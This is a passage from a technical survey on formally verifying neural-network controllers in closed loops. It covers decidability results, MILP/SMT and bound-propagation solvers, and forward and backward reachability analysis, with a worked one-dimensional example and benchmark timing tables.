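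The plant here is as simple as possible. The network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. There is one initial state, and the target is reached when one output equals a given number. Only the width of the layers grows with the length of the program. Schilling and Zimmermann also reduce the six hidden layers to one by computing one layer at each step of the loop. The state then needs extra variables to store the intermediate results and a marker that shows when all seven layers, including the output layer, have finished.

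In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues had already shown that it is undecidable whether every trajectory eventually reaches the goal, even when the plant has no disturbances. Their control loop simulates a Turing machine, a computer with an endless tape. The digits of one real number store the tape to the left of the reading head, and the digits of another store the tape to the right. In this construction, either the plant or the controller can be linear, but not both.

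### Finding violations and proving safety

The reachability problem for the closed loop is still semi-decidable for many plants, meaning that some algorithm always halts with "yes" if the loop can reach the target but may run forever if it cannot. The algorithm only has to simulate the loop when there is one initial state, but with infinitely many it has to track whole sets of states, which Schilling and Zimmermann do with automata.

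The algorithm represents each real number as an infinite string of binary digits. A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many internal states that reads such a string and accepts it if the machine passes through certain marked states infinitely often. Sälzer and colleagues showed earlier that, for every ReLU network, some automaton accepts exactly the strings that pair an input with the correct output. If another automaton describes the plant, the two combine into an automaton for one step of the loop. Composing this automaton with itself repeatedly gives automata for two steps, three steps and so on. At each stage, the algorithm checks whether the automaton accepts any trajectory from the initial set to the target.

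Automata can describe plants that switch between finitely many affine rules with rational coefficients, depending on which polyhedron contains the state and input. Schilling and Zimmermann give adaptive cruise control as an example. The initial and target sets can be more general than polyhedra, such as the set of whole numbers.

For these plants, then, a search that runs long enough will find any safety violation. No algorithm can confirm safety in every case where it holds, because running it alongside the search would decide whether any given loop is safe, and that problem is undecidable. Every sound method for proving safety over unlimited time must therefore fail to prove some safe loops safe.

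This also limits proofs that use an invariant, a set of states that contains every initial state and that the loop never leaves. Every safe loop has an invariant containing no unsafe state, namely the set of all states it can reach, but that set may have no description a computer can use. Some safe loops with a piecewise-affine plant have no such invariant made of finitely many polyhedra with rational coefficients. If every safe loop with such a plant had one, an algorithm could list all sets of this form, test them one by one, and eventually prove each of these loops safe, which is impossible.

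### Bounded and unbounded formulas

Temporal logic verification divides in the same way between limited and unlimited time. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) prove that verification is decidable for bounded LTL and undecidable for full LTL when the plant and the networks in the loop are piecewise affine. These loops may contain several networks, or networks with memory.

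A bounded formula is decidable because it concerns only finitely many states. In the running example with the formula □[0,5](|x| ≤ 4) ∧ ◇[0,5](|x| ≤ 0.5), the controller acts five times and has three linear regions, so a trajectory can pass through them in at most 3⁵ = 243 ways. To violate the formula, a trajectory must either go above 4 or below −4 at one of the six states, which gives 12 cases, or stay more than 0.5 from zero at all six, which gives 64 combinations of signs. Checking 243 × 76 = 18,468 linear programs would therefore decide whether the formula holds, and a good solver would need to check far fewer.

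A decidable verification problem can still require a lot of computation. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues also studied a bounded branching-time logic, which can express that some trajectory has a property as well as that every trajectory does. For plants that can respond in several ways, they found that verification is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

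A finite computation can sometimes still decide an unbounded formula. If every trajectory reaches the goal within some fixed number of steps, "eventually at the goal" is true. If a trajectory returns to an earlier state without having visited the goal, it will repeat itself forever, so the formula is false. Hosseini and colleagues call such a trajectory a lasso. In the running example, the state x = 5 is already a lasso because the loop stays there.

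From x = 5.5, however, the state grows at every step and never repeats, so there is no lasso. The set of all x ≥ 5.5 is invariant and excludes the goal, which proves that this trajectory never reaches the goal. Likewise, the interval from −3 to 3 is invariant, which proves □(|x| ≤ 4) for every start inside it.

Finding an invariant can be difficult even when one exists. Hosseini and colleagues trained a network with 32 recurrent units to balance a pole on a moving cart, and asked whether the pole's angle always stays within a limit. Their program found an invariant for a limit of π/40 in 41 seconds. For the looser limit of π/30, it ran out of time after 10,000 seconds, even though a pole that stays within π/40 also stays within π/30.

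### Nonlinear plants

Most physical plants are not piecewise affine. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that the safety problem is undecidable for plants with nonlinear dynamics, such as the aircraft in ACAS Xu, regardless of the controller. Its method therefore computes a larger set that contains all reachable states and checks that this set includes no unsafe state.

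Another option is to replace the plant with a piecewise-affine approximation. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) does this for a pendulum whose angular velocity update at each step includes the term 0.75 sin θ, where θ is its angle. Hosseini and colleagues use the same approach and consider the restriction insignificant because the approximation can be arbitrarily precise. But a proof about the original plant must treat the remaining error as a disturbance.

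For example, two straight lines that meet the sine curve at 0, π/4 and π/2 differ from it by up to 0.07. In the pendulum, this error can change the velocity by about 0.05 at every step. More lines reduce the disturbance but add more cases to check.

### The objection from exact arithmetic

The Turing-machine construction relies on exact real arithmetic. It stores an endless tape in the digits of a number, which requires unlimited precision that real computers don't have. Schilling and Zimmermann's construction uses only whole numbers, but its counters must be able to grow without limit.

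If the entire loop runs on a computer with numbers of fixed size, it has finitely many states and the problem becomes decidable. A trajectory must eventually repeat a state, so an algorithm can follow it until then. This is no help in practice, because three 64-bit numbers have about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible combinations of values, and at a billion steps per second a trajectory could run for 10⁴¹ years before repeating.

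The plant is usually a physical system modeled with real numbers, even if the controller runs on a computer. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues note that the plant can simulate a Turing machine by itself while the controller does nothing. Rounding the controller's numbers therefore does not make the problem decidable in general.

Rounding changes what the controller computes. When x = 10⁻¹⁷, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds x + 1 to 1, so the network in the running example outputs 0 instead of −10⁻¹⁷. The state then grows by 20 per cent, whereas in exact arithmetic it would shrink to a fifth of its size. The computer's loop therefore violates the property "the state moves closer to zero at every step", which the exact loop satisfies from every non-zero start between −5 and 5. The difference is harmless at this scale, but a proof about the program that the computer runs has to include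 a bound on its rounding errors.

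## Proofs by constraint solvers over a fixed number of steps

A trajectory that violates a bounded formula can be written as a finite list of the states, control inputs and hidden-unit outputs at every step. These values must satisfy the equations of the plant and the network, the first state must lie in the initial set, and the trajectory must violate the formula. A constraint solver searches for values that meet all of these conditions. Any solution is a counterexample, which a simulation can confirm. If the solver proves that no solution exists, every trajectory from the initial set satisfies the formula.

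### One ReLU unit as four inequalities

When the plant is linear, the ReLU units are the only nonlinear part of the closed loop. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) deals with linear constraints in which some variables have to be whole numbers, and one such variable per unit is enough. Suppose a unit's input z lies between a known lower limit L < 0 and a known upper limit U > 0. Let a be a binary variable, which is either 0 or 1, and require that

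- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ U·a
- y ≤ z − L(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z, and the first then gives z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then gives z ≤ 0. In both cases, y = max(0, z).

Solvers usually begin by letting the binary variable a take any value from 0 to 1. This relaxation is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly, but it allows outputs that the unit cannot produce. For a given z, y can take any value from max(0, z) to U(z − L)/(U − L). At z = 0, where the true output is 0, the limits of −1 and 3 in the earlier example allow an output of up to 0.75, while limits of −100 and 100 allow up to 50.

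Limits that are wider than necessary therefore slow the search without making the answer wrong. If the limits are too narrow, they exclude real trajectories, and the solver may prove a false claim. If the limits show that z never changes sign, the unit is affine and needs no binary variable.

### Branch-and-bound

One claim about the network in the running example is that it never outputs more than 1 when x is between −3 and 3. Its output is 1 − p + q, where p = relu(x + 1) and q = relu(x − 1). The input to the first unit ranges from −2 to 4, and the input to the second from −4 to 2. The relaxation requires p to be at least max(0, x + 1) and q to be at most (x + 3)/3, so the largest output it allows is 1.667, at x = −1. This doesn't prove the claim, because 1.667 exceeds 1, and it doesn't give a counterexample, because the second unit's binary variable is 1/3 there rather than 0 or 1.

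The solver splits the problem in two by fixing that variable. With a = 0, q is zero and the output is 1 − p, which is at most 1. With a = 1, x is at least 1 and q = x − 1, so the output is at most −1. Both branches satisfy the claim, so the solver has proved it using three linear programs. This procedure is called branch-and-bound. In a larger network, the solver keeps splitting the undecided branches and stops early if it finds a violation in which every binary variable is 0 or 1. There can be as many as 2ᴺ branches for N units, and since the problem is NP-complete, no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. With limits of −100 and 100 for both units, the first linear program would have allowed an output of 50.

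Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic, do the same case analysis without the binary variables. Reluplex, the solver by Katz and colleagues, modifies the simplex algorithm for linear programming. It treats z and y as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate y = max(0, z), and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. Its successor, Marabou, uses the same method and can also search branches in parallel.

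### Five steps of the running example

To check five steps, the solver needs a copy of the network for each of them:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + 1 − pₜ + qₜ for t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

The ten units need ten binary variables, which have 1,024 combinations. At most 243 of these match a sequence of linear regions, and only nine sequences occur when the trajectory starts between −3 and 3. A trajectory either starts in the middle region and stays there, or spends one to four steps in an outer region before it enters the middle one.

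The limits on each unit's input depend on the range of the state at that step. Simple interval arithmetic, which ignores that p and q depend on the same x, gives a range of −6.6 to 6.6 for x₁ and about −70 to 70 for x₄. Maximising and minimising x₁ subject to the relaxed constraints is better. It gives the exact range, −2.6 to 2.6, which the solver can use to compute the next one. The ranges for x₂, x₃ and x₄ have half-widths of 2.12, 1.544 and 0.853. At step 4, neither x + 1 nor x − 1 can change sign, so two of the binary variables are not needed. The half-width for x₅ is 0.171.

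These ten linear programs prove □[0,5](|x| ≤ 4) ∧ ◇[0,5](|x| ≤ 0.5) without branching. The relaxation gives exact bounds here because the largest and smallest next states occur at the ends of the range, where the relaxed units take their true values. The relaxation is rarely exact for larger networks, so the solver has to branch to close the gap between the relaxed and true bounds.

A solver that receives the whole problem at once also needs the negation of the formula, and additional binary variables can select among the ways to violate it. If the solver then returns "unsatisfiable", the formula holds from every real starting state between −3 and 3. This result does not cover step 6 or other starting states. If the initial set extended to 3.5, the solver could return the trajectory 3.5, 3.2, 2.84, 2.408, 1.890, 1.268, which has not come within 0.5 of zero by step 5.

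### A robot with a laser scanner

Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, verified a control loop that includes a sensor. A robot with linear dynamics moves on a plane among polygonal obstacles. Its laser scanner, which always faces the same way, sends out beams in fixed directions and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. A ReLU network receives the coordinates of the points where the beams hit, relative to the robot, and computes the control input.

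The scan is an affine function of the robot's position within any region where each beam keeps hitting the same edge. For example, a robot s metres from the left wall of a room ten metres wide measures 10 − s with a beam that points right. The scan is not affine overall, because a beam can jump from one wall to another as the robot moves. To find the regions where it is affine, the algorithm draws a line from every obstacle corner in the direction opposite to each beam, until the line hits an obstacle or the boundary. A beam can switch edges only when the robot crosses one of these lines. With 12 corners and 298 beams, the algorithm found 142,487 regions in 87 seconds.

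The method then divides the other state variables, such as velocity, into small intervals. This gives a finite number of cells, and a solver determines for each pair of cells whether the robot could move from one to the other in a single step. The possible moves form a graph. A cell counts as unsafe if it overlaps an obstacle or if the graph has a path from it to a cell that does. The robot never collides if it starts in one of the remaining cells. This guarantee has no time limit, although each solver call covers only one step. The analysis is conservative because a path through the graph can enter a cell at one state and leave it from another, which no real trajectory does. Sun, Zhang and colleagues later extended the encoding to plants with Gaussian noise.

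The solver uses satisfiability modulo convex programming (SMC), which divides the work between two programs. A Boolean satisfiability solver proposes an activation pattern without using the weights. A convex programming solver then checks whether any state produces that pattern and makes the required move. If none does, it looks for a small set of constraints that contradict each other, and the Boolean solver excludes every pattern that contains the same conflict. In the running example, the first unit cannot be inactive while the second is active. Excluding this case at one step reduces the 1,024 combinations to 768, and excluding it at all five leaves 243.

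Many conflicts depend only on the cell where the robot starts, so Sun and colleagues find them in advance and reuse them for every possible move from that cell. In one region, a network with 32 neurons had only 11 possible activation patterns out of 4.3 billion combinations. Finding them took less than three seconds. Depth made this step much harder, as these results for single regions show:

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Possible patterns | Conflicts found | Time |
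|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 68 | 364 | 43 s |
| 2 | 102 | 58 | 5,629 | 293 s |
| 2 | 62 | 35 | 1,692 | 53 s |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 72,051 | 12,620 s |
| 1 | 702 | 1,722 | 6,521 | 8,813 s |

The number of conflicts rises steeply with depth, although the number of possible patterns barely changes. Sun and colleagues explain that a conflict among units in early layers rules out more patterns than one in later layers.

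Preparing the stored conflicts in advance was worth the time. For each of 17 networks, they tested whether a move between two regions was possible, with and without these conflicts. Without them, 14 tests reached the one-hour limit and the other three took 16 to 389 seconds. With them, all 17 tests finished, most in less than 20 seconds and the slowest in 194.

These times are for single regions and single moves, and a complete proof needs many of both. For a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, preparation took about two minutes per region on average. At that rate, preparing all 142,487 regions would take one computer about 200 days, not counting any division of the velocities, although several computers could share the work. The method is more practical with a coarse scanner. Eight beams and eight corners gave 111 regions, which would take less than four hours to prepare at the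 same rate.

### Temporal formulas as ReLU networks

The laser study proves only that the robot avoids obstacles. Other formulas would require the solver to consider more cases, as the negated formula in the running example did, but STL robustness provides a way to include them in the network itself. Robustness is built from minimums and maximums, and one ReLU unit is enough to compute either:

min(r, s) = s − relu(s − r)

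max(r, s) = r + relu(s − r)

If every proposition is an affine inequality, a ReLU network can therefore compute the exact robustness of a trajectory from its states. In the running example, |xₜ| ≤ 4 means 4 − xₜ and 4 + xₜ are both non-negative. The "always" part is the minimum of 12 such expressions over the six states, which takes 11 units to compute. The "eventually" part takes six units to find the smaller of 0.5 − xₜ and 0.5 + xₜ for each state, and five more to find the largest of the six results. One more unit computes the smaller of the two parts.

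Attaching these 23 units to the ten in the unrolled loop gives a single network that takes x₀ as input and outputs the robustness. The formula holds for the whole initial set if the output is positive for every x₀ in that set. The smallest output is 0.329, at x₀ = ±3.

Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) based a verification method on this mapping in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*. If the plant model is also a ReLU network, checking an STL formula becomes a reachability problem for a single ReLU network, which solvers for such networks can handle without changes. However, each step of the horizon makes the network deeper, and the formula adds more layers.

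For controllers with other activation functions, Hashemi and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, which limits how fast its output changes with its input. In the running example, one step of the loop increases the distance between two states by a factor of at most 1.2, and five steps by at most 1.2⁵, or about 2.49. The robustness changes by at most this factor times the distance between starting states. Among 25 simulated starting states, spaced 0.25 apart from −3 to 3, the lowest robustness is 0.329. Every other starting state is within 0.125 of one of these, so its robustness is at most 0.311 lower and still positive. The 25 simulations therefore prove the formula for the whole interval. With the same spacing in four state variables, the proof would need 25⁴ simulations, or 390,625.

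Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, also turn the STL formula into a network, but they consider ReLU units intractable for this kind of analysis. Their units instead compute polynomials in Bernstein form, whose values on an interval always lie between the smallest and largest coefficients, so bounds are quick to compute. They use these bounds to find faults in conventional control software for a water tank and a car engine, where the search can skip every group of program paths that the bounds prove safe. They report that this speeds up the search for violations by up to 98.27 per cent, but the result doesn't show that the method can prove neural controllers correct.

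### Cheaper bounds and more branches

Li and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of SMT and MILP methods partly to their limited use of graphics processors. The verifier they describe, alpha-beta-CROWN, passes affine bounds through the network instead of solving a linear program for each branch. This gives a lower bound of the form c·x + d on the quantity that must stay positive. The verifier minimizes this expression over a box of states in a single calculation, by setting each state variable to its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and to its highest if it is negative. The bounds are usually looser than those from a linear program, but the verifier can process tens of thousands of branches at once.

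Akinwande and colleagues extend this search to the closed loop in a program called CLIPPER, which also accepts nonlinear plants. CLIPPER unrolls the loop into one large calculation and encloses the plant's nonlinear terms between affine bounds. If the result is inconclusive, the program can split on a hidden unit or divide a state variable's range in half at a given step. It uses the bound's gradient to estimate which split will improve the bound most.

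A verifier can divide the state at an intermediate step when it analyses a control loop, but when it analyses a network alone it can divide only the input set or branch on the hidden units. Akinwande and colleagues tested intermediate division on two problems, with 96 branches each. Compared with dividing only the initial set, it made the final sets of states 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller and the runs 25 and 15 per cent longer.

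They also ran CLIPPER and five other tools on 12 reach-avoid problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools. Four of the specifications were false. The table gives the time in seconds to prove the other eight with CLIPPER, two MILP tools, and CORA, which computes reachable sets.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly (MILP) | OVERTVerify (MILP) | CORA |
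|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 12 | 111 | 60.4 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 562 | 984 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 3,941 | 16,348 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | unsupported | unsupported | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | unsupported | unsupported | 7.4 |
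| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive |

CLIPPER was 24 to 800 times as fast as the faster MILP tool on the first two problems and about 50 times as fast on the third. The MILP tools could not be used on the rest, in most cases because the controllers use activation functions other than ReLU. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIPPER represents the set of possible states at each step as an axis-aligned box, which fits poorly when the set rotates.

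None of the six tools proved the quadrotor or the docking specification. The docking problem has only four state variables, so dimension is not the only obstacle. The comparison replaces each continuous-time plant with a discrete-time approximation, so a proof covers the approximate model at its time steps and not the motion between them.

### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

The MILP and SMC encodings are exact for real numbers, but solvers normally use floating-point arithmetic and tolerate small violations of the constraints. Wide limits on the units' outputs can turn these small violations into large errors. Suppose a solver treats a binary variable a as zero when it is within 10⁻⁵ of zero, and one unit has the upper limit U = 10⁶. With a = 10⁻⁵, the constraint y ≤ U·a allows an output of 10 from a unit that should be off. Sun and colleagues cite numerical instability as a reason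 to prefer SMC, which needs no such limits. But their convex programming is also numerical, and they do not analyse its errors.

A false "unsatisfiable" result is more serious than a false counterexample, because simulation will expose a false counterexample, but an "unsatisfiable" result provides no trajectory to check. For example, a network might add 10¹⁷ to x in one layer and subtract it in the next. In exact arithmetic, it returns x. In 64-bit arithmetic, the sum rounds to 10¹⁷ for every x between −4 and 4, so the network returns 0. A solver that uses the same arithmetic could conclude that the output is always 0 for these inputs and prove a claim that is false for the exact network.

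One precaution is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding can only make the bounds looser. Another is to have the solver write a proof that a separate program can check in exact fractions. For linear inequalities, such a proof is short because, by Farkas' lemma, inequalities with no solution can be multiplied by suitable non-negative numbers and added to give an obvious contradiction. For example, suppose the loop is x₁ = 1.2x₀ − 1 when x₀ > 1, and the solver reports that in this case the state cannot go from x₀ ≤ 3 to x₁ ≥ 4. The checker needs only the multiplier 1.2. It multiplies x₀ ≤ 3 by 1.2 and subtracts 1 from both sides to get x₁ ≤ 2.6, which contradicts x₁ ≥ 4.

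A proof from branch-and-bound consists of the tree of splits and a set of multipliers for each final branch. The checker confirms that every split covers both phases of a unit and that every final branch ends in a contradiction. It does not search, so it can be far simpler than the solver, but it must process every final branch, and there may be millions.

A correct proof of this kind shows only that the constraints have no solution. The constraints must also describe the plant, the network and the formula correctly, and a mistake in translating the formula would go unnoticed. *GradSTL* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a program that computes STL robustness and a formal proof that its results agree with the standard meaning of STL for any finite signal. The program is mainly for training neural networks on the robustness value, so it does not check the constraints given to a solver.

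## Proofs by computing reachable sets

A solver that unrolls the closed loop handles all the steps at once, so its problem grows with the horizon. Forward reachability analysis handles one step at a time. It starts from the set of initial states X₀, computes a set X₁ containing every state the loop can reach in one step, computes X₂ from X₁ in the same way, and continues up to the horizon. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no trajectory reaches one within the horizon.

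In each round, the program bounds the network's outputs over the current set of states, then passes the states and outputs through the plant model to get the next set. The method stays sound when a set is too large, because the set still contains every state the system can reach at that step. But it may also contain unsafe states that the system never reaches, and then the analysis is inconclusive.

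### Lost dependence and growing sets

The simplest program stores one range for the state and another for the input. In the running example this gives the loose bound of 4.6 on the next state, so the proof of □[0,5](|x| ≤ 4) fails at the first step. The bound gets looser with each later step, because a range with half-width r becomes one with half-width 1.2r + 1. By step 5 the half-width is 14.9, although every real trajectory is then within 0.171 of zero.

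Computing separate ranges for the state and the input ignores how the input depends on the state. Substituting the network's formula for each linear region into the plant restores that dependence, because the program can then pass the set through the three pieces of the closed loop one at a time. The part from 1 to 3 moves to between 0.2 and 2.6, the part from −1 to 1 shrinks to between −0.2 and 0.2, and the part below −1 mirrors the part above 1. X₁ runs from −2.6 to 2.6, and the later sets match the ranges from the linear programs, shrinking to a half-width of 0.171 at step 5. These sets prove both halves of the bounded formula.

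Splitting the range without substituting the formulas would not be enough. In the middle region, x and u both range from −1 to 1, so treating them as independent allows a next state of up to 2.2. The half-width would stay at 2.2 from step 2 onwards, which proves that the state stays within 4 of zero but not that it ever comes within 0.5. Splitting the range into intervals 0.1 wide at every step does work, giving a bound of 0.26 at step 5. The initial range then needs 60 intervals, and a plant with four state variables would need 60⁴, or about 13 million boxes.

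With several state variables, enclosing sets in simple shapes adds further error, known as the wrapping effect. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, and the program encloses each set in an upright box. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box √2 times as wide. After eight steps the real set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, describe this effect in early tools, which computed the controller's output range and passed it to a separate program for the plant. Each analysis was accurate by itself, but the combined bounds became loose after a few control steps.

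### What each kind of set keeps

Most reachability tools reduce these errors by describing the state and the input with the same variables. A star set consists of a centre, direction vectors, and coefficients for those vectors that satisfy linear inequalities. An affine function changes only the centre and the vectors. At a ReLU unit whose input can have either sign, the program splits the star in two and adds an inequality for the sign to each half. The result is exact. In the running example, X₀ is x = α with −3 ≤ α ≤ 3, and one of the three stars after the first step is x = 1.2α − 1 with 1 ≤ α ≤ 3. The number of stars is 3, 5, 7, 9 and 9 over the five steps, but in a large network it can double at every unit. Zhang and colleagues note that the tool NNV can compute exact reachable sets only for linear plants.

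A zonotope also has a centre and direction vectors, but each coefficient varies independently between −1 and 1. This makes it cheap to compute with, and it never needs to split. The price is an additional error term for every ReLU unit whose sign is uncertain. With x = 3α, the standard enclosures of the two units in the example are

relu(x + 1) = 2α + 4/3 + (2/3)β

relu(x − 1) = α + 1/3 + (2/3)γ

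where β and γ are the new coefficients. The network's output is then −α − (2/3)β + (2/3)γ, and the next state is 2.6α − (2/3)β + (2/3)γ. The plant's term 3.6α and the controller's −α partly cancel, because both use the same α. The two error terms do not cancel, so the half-width is 3.93 instead of 2.6.

Tools based on CROWN, a method for bounding a network's output, choose different lines for the upper and lower bounds. They start at the output and work backwards through the layers. To find the largest value of x⁺ = 1.2x + 1 − relu(x + 1) + relu(x − 1), CROWN needs a lower bound on the first unit, which has a minus sign, and an upper bound on the second. It can use x + 1 and (x + 3)/3, which give

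x⁺ ≤ (8/15)x + 1

At x = 3 this bound is exactly 2.6. The two lines touch the true functions at that end of the range, where the largest next state occurs. A zonotope has to enclose each unit between two parallel lines, so it cannot use this pair. Here are the half-widths for the whole example:

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges for x and u | 4.6 | 6.52 | 8.82 | 11.59 | 14.91 |
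| Separate ranges, split by region | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Zonotope, no splitting | 3.93 | 5.56 | 8.36 | 13.15 | 21.32 |
| CROWN bounds | 2.6 | 2.12 | 1.544 | 0.853 | 0.171 |
| Star sets (exact) | 2.6 | 2.12 | 1.544 | 0.853 | 0.171 |

The zonotope is worse than separate ranges because its enclosure allows outputs larger than 1 in magnitude, which the network never produces. CROWN's bounds are usually not exact for larger networks.

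Nonlinear plants turn flat-sided sets into curved ones. Polynomial zonotopes can represent these curved sets because they allow powers and products of the coefficients. For example, the points (α, α²) form part of a parabola, which an ordinary zonotope would have to enclose in a parallelogram. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that contains the remaining error. For angles up to 0.5 radians, θ − θ³/6 differs from sin θ by less than 0.0003, so a Taylor model of a pendulum can be very accurate. Taylor models are less suited to ReLU units, which have no Taylor expansion at zero. Tools from 2019 to 2021 handled this by fitting a polynomial and an error band to the network, or by supporting only smooth activation functions.

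DeepNNC, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, computes the range at each time directly from X₀, using simulations and a Lipschitz constant. Because it does not pass sets from step to step, errors do not accumulate. In their 2023 tests, it was on average between 37 and 768 times as fast as three Taylor-model tools. But it searches one state variable at a time, with each search nested inside another, so its running time rises steeply with the number of variables.

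### From sets to temporal formulas

A sequence of sets can prove a bounded temporal formula. If a proposition holds at every state in Xₜ, it is true at step t for every trajectory. Showing that it holds for the whole set at every step proves "always", and showing this at one step proves "eventually". In the running example, all of X₅ is within 0.5 of zero, which proves the "eventually" part.

This test for "eventually" can fail even when the sets are exact. Consider a cart that moves one metre per step and starts anywhere between 0 and 2 metres along a track. The goal is the stretch from 2.5 to 3.5 metres. Every trajectory visits the goal, because it is as long as one step. However, the reachable set is always two metres long, so it never fits inside the goal. The trajectories are never all in the goal at the same step. Splitting the initial set solves the problem in this case. Carts that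 start between 0 and 0.5 are all in the goal at step 3, those between 0.5 and 1.5 at step 2, and those between 1.5 and 2 at step 1.

Separate sets also lose the connection between a state and its successors. Every trajectory in the running example keeps the same sign from one step to the next, but this does not follow from the ranges −3 to 3 and −2.6 to 2.6. Star sets preserve the connection because the same α appears at both steps. When α is between 1 and 3, x₀ = α and x₁ = 1.2α − 1 are both positive. The robustness networks of Hashemi and colleagues also preserve it, since they evaluate the formula on whole trajectories.

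### Working backwards from the target

Backward reachability finds the states that lead to a target. When the plant has disturbances, the may set contains every state from which some permitted disturbance leads to the target, and the must set contains every state from which all permitted disturbances do. To prove that the loop avoids an unsafe target, the analysis computes a superset of the may set and checks that this superset contains no initial state. To prove that the loop reaches a goal, the analysis computes a subset of the must set and checks that this subset contains every initial state.

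Suppose the running example has a disturbance of up to 0.5. The state can exceed 4 at the next step if 1.2x − 1 + 0.5 > 4, which means x > 3.75. This boundary is 3.54 two steps before the violation, 3.002 six steps before and 2.92 seven steps before. The initial set extends to 3, so the loop can first violate the specification at step 7, which agrees with the earlier forward calculation for this disturbance.

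Backward sets also easily handle different arrival times. In the cart example, the must sets for one, two and three steps are 1.5 to 2.5, 0.5 to 1.5, and −0.5 to 0.5 metres. Together they cover every starting position, which proves "eventually" without having to choose where to split.

This is difficult because a network generally has no inverse. The example's network outputs −1 for every x ≥ 1, so the output does not determine the state. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind CLIPPER, instead uses a MILP solver to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the loop can reach the target. These values give a box around the may set. The first box is usually far too large, because the solver must search the plant's whole operating domain, where its bounds on the nonlinear terms are loose.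 The program therefore uses the box as a new, smaller domain, recomputes the bounds, and repeats until the box barely shrinks.

For the must set, their best method samples states from the outer box and keeps those from which every possible next state lies in the target. It then fits a box inside the convex hull of these samples. Sampling doesn't check the states between the samples, so a forward analysis has to confirm that the entire box leads to the target.

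With domain refinement, the final box for five steps back from the unsafe set of a six-variable attitude-control problem had less than 1/2,900 of the volume of the box from an earlier tool, and took less time to compute. The earlier tool often reached its limit of 900 seconds per solver call, which accounts for part of the gap. The sampling method took about 90 minutes to find inner boxes for the same problem, and the boxes were tiny.

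### Meeting in the middle

The FaBRIC strategy combines forward and backward reachability. For a horizon of T steps, it runs F steps forward from the initial set and B steps backward from the target, with F + B = T. If the forward set at step F lies inside the inner backward set, every trajectory is in the goal at step T. For safety, the forward sets must contain no unsafe state, and the last of them must not overlap any of the outer backward sets.

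Akinwande and colleagues define the goal requirement in two ways. The forward definition lets each initial state have its own arrival time, while the backward definition requires one time that works for all of them. The cart satisfies only the forward definition. FaBRIC's test uses a single final step, so it could not prove the cart's specification without splitting the initial set or combining backward sets from different steps.

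They tested FaBRIC against forward analysis alone on three problems, each with three sizes of network. The times in seconds for the medium networks were:

| Problem | State variables | Steps forward + backward | Forward only | FaBRIC: goal | FaBRIC: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 15 + 5 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 47 + 3 | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 8 + 2 | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

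One forward run checks both properties, whereas FaBRIC needs a backward run for each, so a fair comparison adds FaBRIC's two times. On that basis, FaBRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast on the unicycle, but took about twice as long on attitude control and eight times as long on the cart. It could also save time when only safety is being checked. The researchers chose the numbers of forward and backward steps by hand, and a better division might change the results.

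The safety proof also assumes that the loop stays inside the operating domain, since the backward search ignores trajectories that leave it. The published unicycle problem does not meet this condition, because its domain limits the speed to between −1 and 1 but the vehicle starts at about 1.5. This may be a misprint, but anyone relying on the proof would need to check.

### When the controller gets the wrong state

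So far the controller has received the exact state. Reachability analysis can account for sensor errors by enclosing the network's outputs over every possible reading for each state. If the sensor in the running example can be wrong by up to 0.3, the worst reading from x = 3 still produces the full correction of −1. The half-widths are unchanged through step 4, and although the half-width at step 5 is 0.471 instead of 0.171, the bounded formula still holds. With errors of up to 1, the half-width settles at 1.25, so the analysis proves safety but cannot prove that the state comes within 0.5 of zero. A sensor that always reads one unit too high does keep the state from getting that close.

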